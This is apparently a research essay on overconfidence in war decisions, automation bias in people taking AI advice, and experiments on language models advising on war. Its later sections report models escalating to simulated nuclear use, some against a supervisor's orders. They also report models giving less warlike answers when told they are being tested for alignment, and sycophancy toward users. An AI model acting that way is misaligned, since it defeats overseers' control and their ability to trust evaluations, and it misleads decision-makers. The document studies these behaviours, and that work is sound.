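Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from reports that Canadian intelligence analysts had written as part of their normal work. According to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the forecasts came from two teams that cover the Middle East and Africa and advise government leaders. One of the researchers gives the example, in Policy Options, of a forecast that it was "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The researchers counted "very unlikely" as one chance in ten.

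The study found that the analysts had very good calibration and very good discrimination, meaning they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Where the forecasts went wrong, the analysts were underconfident, the opposite of what Friedman's survey found.

American records are more mixed. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 US assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to the agencies learning from their early failures. Friedman, summarising the same work, describes the early judgments as quite overconfident.

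Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found poor overall calibration in 99 forecasts by US analysts on a range of subjects, with overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. The analysts' reports didn't give numerical probabilities, so readers had to estimate the probability each report implied, and the readers' estimates correlated strongly with their own beliefs. The calibration results may therefore reflect the readers' beliefs as much as the reports.

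### Why quick answers and written reports differ

Officials in Friedman's survey had only a moment for each statement, whereas an analyst writing for a minister has far longer and expects to answer for the result. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that people who must account for their judgments, and who constantly hear warnings about overconfidence, are likely to move their estimates towards the middle of the probability scale. Leaders then get less information from the reports than the analysts have. The paper also cites experiments in which analysts were underconfident on set tasks, which suggests that the caution comes partly from the profession and not only from the slow process of writing reports.

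The questions differ too. Friedman chose his, and most participants didn't know most of the answers, whereas analysts have some say over what they forecast, and many of their forecasts are easy. Hardly any pair of countries goes to war in a given six months, so an analyst who says "very unlikely" will nearly always be right. If such wars start one time in fifty and researchers score "very unlikely" as one in ten, she will look underconfident even if she meant about one in fifty. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the Canadian study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier work in which experts had done much worse.

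So the archives don't refute the survey. The same person may well be overconfident in a classroom and underconfident in a signed report. Friedman makes a reasonable case that leaders deciding whether to go to war are closer to the classroom state of mind, because first impressions tend to anchor later judgments and leaders often work without the structured methods that analysts use. He points to senior members of the George W. Bush administration, who put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that the army could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

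A cautious estimate can also sound more optimistic by the time it reaches a leader. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30 percent. The report that went to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand that the odds were not very good.

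Most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so most governments couldn't say which of these errors they are prone to. That makes the errors hard to correct, whether by training or by software, because pushing every estimate towards 50 percent helps if staff are overconfident but makes their estimates worse if they are underconfident.

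### From confidence to attack

The closest experimental evidence linking overconfidence to attack comes from *Overconfidence in Wargames*, by Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006). Players acted as national leaders in a simulated conflict and predicted how well they would do. On average they did worse than they predicted, and the more a player overestimated their prospects, the more likely they were to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone was correlated with higher expectations across the whole group but not within either sex, so the researchers couldn't separate any effect of the hormone from other differences between the sexes.

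The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about war. First, the researchers measured confidence and did not assign it at random, so people who like attacking may also think well of themselves without either trait causing the other. Second, they measured an inflated view of one's own prospects, while Friedman measured excessive certainty about anything. An official could be too certain in general without overrating their own side, and it is overrating one's own side that enters the bargaining condition directly.

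Overconfidence may also sometimes benefit states. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes an agent-based model, a simulation in which many imaginary states follow set rules and compete. Overconfident states have an advantage over accurate ones in the model because they attempt more conquests, and some succeed. If real states resemble these, that would help to explain why the bias persists.

### Whether colleagues catch the mistake

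Leaders seldom decide on war entirely alone, but advisers may not correct their biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on three biases that make people more warlike: taking bigger risks to avoid a loss, reading hostile intent into an adversary's actions, and valuing a proposal less because the adversary made it. Deciding in a group did not significantly reduce these biases, whether a leader made the decision or the members decided together. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as the rest and slightly more prone to disagreement.

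In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the result to Ukraine, suggesting that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation would probably not stop him.

The groups did not do worse than individuals either, which counts against the common belief, repeated in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, that groups and organisations make such biases worse. But overconfidence was not one of the three biases tested, so the experiments don't show how groups affect inflated estimates of the chance of victory. Friedman cites research suggesting that discussion can help when members bring different information, but can lead people who already agree to a more extreme position. A cabinet picked for loyalty, the kind that worried McDermott, looks more like a group of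 people who already agree.

The officials in Friedman's survey judged facts they couldn't influence, with no career at stake, in a session that covered dozens of unrelated subjects. A cabinet deciding on war judges one plan, often its own, using secret intelligence that no survey could include. Real stakes might make its members more careful than the surveyed officials, but attachment to the plan might make them less careful, and the survey can't show which effect is stronger. It also didn't include heads of government, who may differ from colonels in many ways, including how much self-confidence they needed to win office.

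It also can't show how much the odds affect the decision. A cabinet that puts its chance of victory at 40 percent may still attack if it expects to be weaker next year, and training its members to say 35 percent would not change that decision.

Records of meetings provide evidence about real decision-makers, which the surveys lack. Kertzer (2022) described records of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with an estimate of how hawkish each of 1,073 participants was. He and his co-authors argue that advisers' leanings towards or against force shape what the state does, through what the advisers contribute to these discussions. But an adviser can favour force and still judge the odds accurately. To score a cabinet the way Friedman scored his classes, a researcher would need its members to have written down their probabilities before any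 fighting, in many crises, including those in which they decided to stay at peace.

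## Experiments on people who take advice from an algorithm

Most of the officials in Friedman's survey would have scored better if they had been less confident. Advice from a well-calibrated system might have lowered their confidence, if they had listened to it. Researchers have tested whether people listen to advice from machines, though mostly on questions much simpler than whether a war can be won. The results look contradictory, with people adopting a machine's wrong answers in some experiments and trusting a human source over a machine in others.

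### How a little knowledge of AI changes reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with 1,000 people each from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The samples represent all adults, except in Russia and China, where they cover only people in cities.

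Participants learned to recognise an aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers a "team member" offered advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers randomly chose these details and whether the advice was right, so even the well-tested adviser was wrong half the time.

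Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time will differ from the first answer about half the time, so participants switched to the advised answer in at most about 46 percent of the disagreements.

How often participants changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this with two quiz questions, along with questions about programming, AI products and how much each person had heard or read about AI. After adjusting for age, education and other factors, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. When measured by familiarity alone, which mainly reflects exposure to news and talk about AI, the rate rose more steeply,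 from 19 percent to 29, before falling to 22.

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. On their account, people who have heard a little about AI think they understand it but don't know enough to see where it fails. Reliance peaked at roughly the average score, so a typical adult was close to the level of knowledge at which people relied on AI most. If ministers know about as much about AI as other adults do, they are probably close to that level too.

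The high end of the curve is based on only 25 of the 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers also couldn't assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who know a lot about it may resist its advice for some other reason, such as a general habit of checking things.

Changing an answer isn't an error in itself, so it is more useful to ask whether the changes corrected mistakes. A 20 percent switching rate is not obviously too low when the advice is wrong half the time, although Horowitz and Kahn describe the least informed people as slightly averse to algorithms. Among participants who had done badly during practice and knew little about AI, around half of the changes made on the algorithm's advice corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one. Among those who had done badly during practice but knew most about AI, nearly 70 percent of the changes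 were corrections.

Many participants could hardly do the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of aircraft apart has no evidence for rejecting bad advice, so it is reasonable for them to follow an adviser with "extensive testing". Automation bias, as defined earlier, means following a machine against the evidence at hand, and these participants had very little. Participants who got all five practice pictures right gave way to the algorithm 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

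### Whether military training helps

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that the public would identify aircraft differently from soldiers who do it professionally. A later experiment suggests that training may make a difference. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

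The researchers then looked at the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, where a careful participant could tell whether the advice was right by comparing the picture with the guide.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials counted | 9.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Followed wrong advice, model's estimate for trials where the advice was wrong | 18.2 percent | 8.3 percent |
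| Did not follow right advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1 percent | 44.4 percent |

The first two rows both measure how often people followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The first row uses all trials, 1,592 by civilians and 516 by cadets. The advice was right in about half of these, and leaving those trials out roughly doubles the rate. The second row comes from a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

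The third row is harder to interpret. If the advice was right in half the trials, both groups failed to follow right advice about nine times in ten, which probably reflects how the rounds were counted rather than extraordinary stubbornness. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a participant changes an answer to match it. They say they counted rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are about what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each and advice from the algorithm in four rounds out of nine makes 1,560). If they did count every such round, a cadet who correctly chose "enemy", received the advice "enemy" and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice.

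The 45 percent figure probably overstates algorithm aversion by a wide margin. It also can't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse, since cadets were better at the task and presumably had more correct first answers to keep. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

The civilians took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison because the aircraft pictures had not changed and the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. They accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI must come from those three extra years. It is hard to guess what a new civilian sample would do, because on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people who went from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little should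 now defer more than in 2022, and people who went from a little to a lot should defer less.

The two groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 percent of them were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52 percent. Anyone who can read the wing shapes can see when the advice is wrong, so the cadets' advantage may come more from skill with the pictures than from good judgment about when to trust the algorithm. The gap remains in the regression after adjusting for practice scores, but those scores are a crude measure of skill because they come from only five pictures.

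Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making helped, but accept that they can't prove it. Their regression gives the idea mixed support, because being a cadet predicted fewer errors but knowledge of AI did not once the other factors were in the model. Cadets may have made fewer errors because of military training, selection into West Point, or the kind of person who volunteers for a survey.

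The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing" as when it was described as still being developed, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The description made no difference to how often the advice was right, but the cadets believed what the researchers told them. Kahn and colleagues regard this as properly calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. A minister would have to rely on a similar description, often from the people who built or bought the software.

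The experiment tests only errors of commission. Participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people overlook things that a machine fails to flag.

### When the machine recommends a strike

*Black Box Warfare*, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July 2026, comes closer to a decision with victims than a survey on identifying aircraft, where a mistake harms no one. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged possible strikes with a replica of an AI targeting system that the armed forces use. The abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when many civilians were at risk.

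In a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what seems to be the same work, an experiment he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, and the researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for assuming such bias so often, without evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but he also says that this is a single study with clear limitations.

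His result concerns the source of the advice, so we can't tell from it whether the participants approved too many strikes or too few. Suppose that officers approve 70 of 100 proposed strikes when human analysts recommend them and 60 of 100 when a machine does, but only 50 in each set are justified. The officers favor the analysts over the machine, yet they still approve ten strikes too many on the machine's advice. His finding is therefore consistent with the errors that Kahn and colleagues counted by comparing participants' answers with the truth.

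When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and machine advice disappeared. *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. More trust is an improvement if the recommendation is sound, but explaining a wrong one could either expose the mistake or make it more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which concludes that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people check the output for themselves. It adds that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

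A war forecast that comes with an explanation could have this problem. An intelligence officer who sees where a target's phone was last night can check that location against other reports. A minister who reads that the enemy's morale is "low" because of desertions and late pay learns what went into the estimate, but not whether morale will collapse once fighting starts. The explanation might strengthen the illusion of validity that McDermott described.

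Senior officers also say that their trust in an AI system depends on what it is used for. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's purpose, precision and independence from human control, the casualties that resulted, the rules that governed it and the other countries that used it. Officers rated their trust in the system after each description, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people judge them all together.

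Average trust rose with the system's precision, from 0.59 for moderate to 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers trusted systems for gathering intelligence (0.68) and protecting troops (0.66) more than those for carrying out strikes. They also preferred some human control and international regulation.

Lushenko presents this as evidence about AI in strategic-level decisions, which would include decisions on war. The scenario fits that description poorly. Officers imagined that the US Army had adopted a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful enemy, so the decision to fight had already been made, and the system ran on a ground, air or space platform. Lushenko thinks officers' attitudes carry over from the battlefield to the war room, although he also cites research showing that soldiers distinguish between the two.

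The officers also received no advice from a machine. Lushenko measured what they said about trusting one, and he notes that trust can turn into over-reliance. People can distrust machines in general and still accept the next answer one gives them. Lushenko's results still make it likely that claims about a system's precision will influence senior officers, perhaps even when the system predicts the outcome of an invasion and such claims are hardest to test.

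### People who ask a chatbot

Officials are also likely to use AI in the form of a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) of the Wharton School tested how people use a chatbot on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

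In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles and could consult a chatbot if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. Participants who consulted it usually adopted its wrong answers. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

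Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". In one experiment they put participants under time pressure, and in another they paid them for right answers and told them how they were doing. Both changes affected the scores, but participants kept adopting the chatbot's mistakes.

The rise in confidence may matter more for war than the wrong answers. Friedman improved officials' scores mainly by making them less certain, while the chatbot made its users more certain. A leader already inclined to attack could become surer of that view after using such a system, without having better grounds for it.

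### Why the results disagree

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because people also have to bother to check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they only had to look at the picture again. An answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is also quick to check, since a ten-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Yet people who asked the chatbot about such puzzles mostly adopted its wrong answers. In the strike experiments, participants were warier of the machine when they had less information to judge it by. That wariness seems to depend on knowing that something is at stake, and people have little reason to be careful with a bat-and-ball puzzle.

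Stakes affect who gets blamed as well as how hard people think. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who rejects the machine's target has usually chosen inaction, and may have done so because he didn't want to kill people on a computer's recommendation, whatever he thought of its accuracy. A leader with the same reluctance would be more likely to resist a machine that recommended war than one that recommended waiting. The opposite could happen if the leader believed that his country would be attacked unless it attacked first, because waiting would then seem reckless.

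Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about four points after advice from a human analyst. The harder rounds allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, when participants may have been tired. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

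Accidents in real operations suggest that people under pressure can either reject an automated system's output or defer to it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot missile batteries in 2003, in which three people died. The automated systems made a mistake, and the crews' usual practice was to rely on the automated settings. In each case the crew may have gone with what they already expected or usually did. That is a guess from a handful of accidents, but if it is also true of cabinets, an urgent crisis would favour whichever plan already existed.

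Seeing a system succeed repeatedly also seems to influence people more than being told it is reliable. Telling members of the general public that the algorithm was well tested raised the rate at which they changed their answers by less than two percentage points. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Seeing a system fail can make people distrust it even if it is usually right.

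This could be dangerous in a system that warns of attacks. Most armies don't invade their neighbours in most months, so a program that reports "no attack expected" every morning will build up an almost perfect record. Officials would have good reason to trust it on quiet days, and would probably still trust it on the day an attack was coming. If the program once raised a false alarm, they might ignore the next alarm.

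Self-confidence presumably also affects how much people rely on advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with higher practice scores relied on it less, though those scores measure skill as well as confidence. If confidence alone has the same effect, the overconfident leaders who most need correction would be the least likely to accept it.

### Advice that nobody can check

Participants in the aircraft test could work out the right answer in seconds, and researchers could mark their answers immediately. But only a war would test a forecast of whether an invasion will succeed, and even a defeat wouldn't prove that a forecast of a 60 percent chance of victory was wrong.

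That makes automation bias itself difficult to identify. For aircraft, Kahn and colleagues could count how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. For a forecast, a researcher would have to compare how much weight officials give a system with how much it deserves, which nobody knows precisely because there are few past wars to test it on.

Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft rounds out of this analysis because some of them hid a feature completely, so participants could not verify the advice. Those rounds most resemble a war forecast. Participants deferred to the advice more often in them, and sometimes they were right to, since following a good adviser is sensible when you can't see for yourself. The cadets' low error rate comes from the easier rounds and may not carry over to a decision on war, because a cadet who spots the wrong tail shape in ten seconds may have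 no comparable way to spot a wrong assumption about the enemy's reserves.

Experiments that record only either-or answers also miss changes in confidence that don't change the answer. In the bargaining example, a rise from 58 to 63 percent in each government's estimate of its chance of victory was enough to rule out a deal. An experimenter who asked the leaders "Will you win?" before and after they saw the system's output would have heard "yes" both times and recorded that the advice had no influence.

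These experiments also leave out cases where the machine agrees with its user, which is how false corroboration arises. Researchers look for disagreement because it lets them see when people defer to the machine. To test for false corroboration, an experimenter could ask officers for the probability that an attack would succeed, show them an assessment built entirely on their own assumptions, and ask again. Officers who understood where the assessment came from should not become more confident. Shaw and Nave come closest to measuring this, since they recorded confidence as well as answers, but their chatbot did not simply repeat what the user had told it.

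The participants also had no reason to prefer one answer to another, whether they were judging if an aircraft was hostile or solving a puzzle. A leader who has staked his position on a quick victory may accept a system's estimate of 63 percent and find fault with the same system when its estimate is 35 percent. None of these researchers gave participants a plan to defend, so they could not test whether people trust a machine more when it gives the answer they want.

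## Experiments on language models asked to advise on war

A leader who trusts a system only when it agrees with him is in more danger if it agrees often. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether language models tend to favor or oppose the use of force. Some have had models act as governments in a simulated crisis, and others have given models a short description of a possible war and asked for a score or a choice from a list.

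### Simulated crises

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues cast five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulations that involved invasions and cyberattacks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation early on. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear actions.

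Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes their result as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, report only that they could be. Both note that changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices. Payne adds that the models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness if the question is whether a particular rival will fight.

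All these models are now old. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer ones, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, and found similar behaviour. Better reasoning did not reduce it, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

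King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 percent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) misreads this result, reporting that nuclear weapons "were used" in 95 percent of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more violent one.

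Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so he can't attribute the whole change to time pressure. If time pressure does matter, military staff who tell a system the army must move by Friday could get more warlike advice than staff who leave the date out.

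The models also sometimes underestimated their rivals. Near the end of one twelve-turn crisis, Claude held most of the disputed territory. It wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not acted on an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Jagow made a similar mistake in 1914 when he expected Russia to bluster and back down. On average, though, GPT-5.2 forecast less aggression than its opponents showed, Gemini forecast more, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

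Models have shown some of the same optimism about real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) limited models to the information available at each point in the 2026 Middle East conflict, and their early answers predicted rapid containment.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with groups of MBA students. The students had played through crises involving Greenland, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire, choosing from fixed lists of economic, security and political actions. The models then received the same briefings and lists. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students escalated too.

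Most of the models' explanations emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the actions became harsher. A minister who reads the explanation more closely than the action might therefore think a recommendation is milder than it is. The comparison with students can't show that the models chose badly, because the students were not cabinet ministers and nobody knows which actions would have worked.

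*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines which targets models choose once fighting has begun. In 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all three models selected civilian targets, which international humanitarian law forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian harm that models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The study covers the conduct of war, not the decision to start one, but the increase is relevant to that decision because a system that accepts more harm as a crisis goes on may recommend steps that it would have rejected earlier.

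### Recommending a course of action

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend what a named state should do, a task closer to advising a leader than to playing one. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about nuclear escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

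The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of escalation answers, but recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini chose both "no escalation" (58 percent of answers) and nuclear use more often than any other model.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country they advised. Across all eight models, the nuclear share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Drinkall also compared three regions to look for regional bias.

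For rivals who consult the same models, the difference matters more than its cause. Pakistan's share was 20 percent, the second highest, while India's was among the three lowest. Two governments in the same crisis could therefore receive advice that differs in force, even if they had bought identical software.

The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a threat in one run out of five on average, an aide who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, and could show the minister only that answer.

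### Which facts move the answer

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, examined which considerations lead a model to favour war. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the leader of "country A", who was deciding on a military intervention. Each prompt included seven forecasts from analysts, each either "high" or "low", and the model answered with a number from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Each model scored all 128 possible combinations of forecasts ten times.

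The models mostly leaned against invading, with an average score of 19. Scores varied widely between models, with GPT-5 averaging 2.8 and Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite almost 40. A regression estimated how much each forecast changed the score.

| Forecast changed from "low" to "high" | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support | +14.3 |
| Probability of victory | +12.6 |
| Civilian casualties at home | −6.4 |
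| Foreign civilian casualties | −5.8 |
| International sanctions | −5.8 |
| Economic shock at home | −4.7 |
| Military casualties | −3.7 |

Probability of victory had the largest effect in both OpenAI models, while domestic support had the largest effect in the four models from Anthropic and Google. Chupilkin finds it surprising and somewhat concerning that casualties did not outweigh these factors.

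An adviser should consider the odds of winning, but the danger lies in where those odds come from. In Chupilkin's prompt they come from unnamed analysts, but in a government they would often come from the staff who wrote the war plan. If the staff overrate their chances and enter "high" in the prompt, the model's support for war rises because of their error. That support then falsely corroborates the staff's judgment, even without any flattery from the model.

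The word "high" is also too vague to show how likely victory is. Kennedy's planners described a 30 percent chance as "a fair chance". A staff could do the same in a prompt, and the model could not recover the number.

Chupilkin's prompt contained no evidence about either army and required a single number with no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a model would challenge the staff's estimate if it could. A system with access to both sides' order of battle might do so.

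If a staff corrected its cost estimates, a model's advice might change little. When Chupilkin gave GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini actual numbers, the size of the economic shock had no measurable effect on their scores. The number of foreign civilian deaths did affect GPT-5 mini, whose score fell to zero at 100,000 deaths. GPT-5's scores were close to zero throughout, so they had little room to fall. The costs of war help keep states at peace, and an adviser that ignores their size would remove that restraint.

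The user also supplies the purpose of the war. GPT-5's average score was about 3 when the prompt gave no aim or described great-power competition. It was 19.8 when the stated aim was to prevent mass atrocities, 19.3 for defending a treaty ally and 14.5 for removing an imminent nuclear threat. In the humanitarian case, a high probability of victory added 24 points. Governments usually describe their wars, even to themselves, as defensive or humanitarian, so a leader's account of his motives could make the advice more favourable before anyone had examined those motives.

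### One sentence about testing

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did a similar task. The prompt described a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy, with five forecasts instead of seven. Each model scored all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated this with one extra sentence at the start of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

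| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to start the war (0 to 100) | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Models for which probability of success weighed most | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Models for which civilian victims weighed most | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Effect of high probability of success, in standard deviations | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Effect of high civilian victims, in standard deviations | 0.81 | 0.88 |

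Willingness fell in all 20 models, and the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Because the extra sentence lowered the scores and narrowed their range, the last two rows measure each effect relative to the spread of a model's own scores. By that measure, civilian victims moved to first place mainly because success counted for less. The weight on civilians rose, but by little enough that it could be chance, and the weight on military deaths and economic cost fell.

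This weakens every test described so far, since a model may respond to signs that it is in a test even when nobody mentions one. Chupilkin cites research showing that models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, and a request to rate a war by "country A" with a single number looks like one. His score of 20.7 without the extra sentence might therefore be lower than the score the same models would give an official at work. Nobody has shown this, and the effect could differ in simulated crises, where a model that treats the crisis as a game might try harder to win because no one can die.

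A developer who describes the purpose of a test in the prompt could produce a reassuring safety report without meaning to mislead anyone. Chupilkin recommends that auditors run each test with and without such a description and compare the results. He doesn't claim that the models deceive their testers. He acknowledges that he tried only one description, a very direct sentence, and did not register his analysis plan in advance.

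Governments might want to add a line about human values to a system's permanent instructions. On this evidence, the line would make the advice less warlike, partly by making it depend less on whether the war could be won. That could also weaken the warning that a leader set on attacking needs when the chance of success is low.

### A leader who asks for support

Users of a real system will usually have an opinion, and language models tend to agree with the opinions users express. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), developers adjust models to win people's approval, and people sometimes prefer a polished, agreeable answer to a correct one. It adds that a model that has inferred its user's view may overstate its confidence in that view, which would be especially harmful in decision support.

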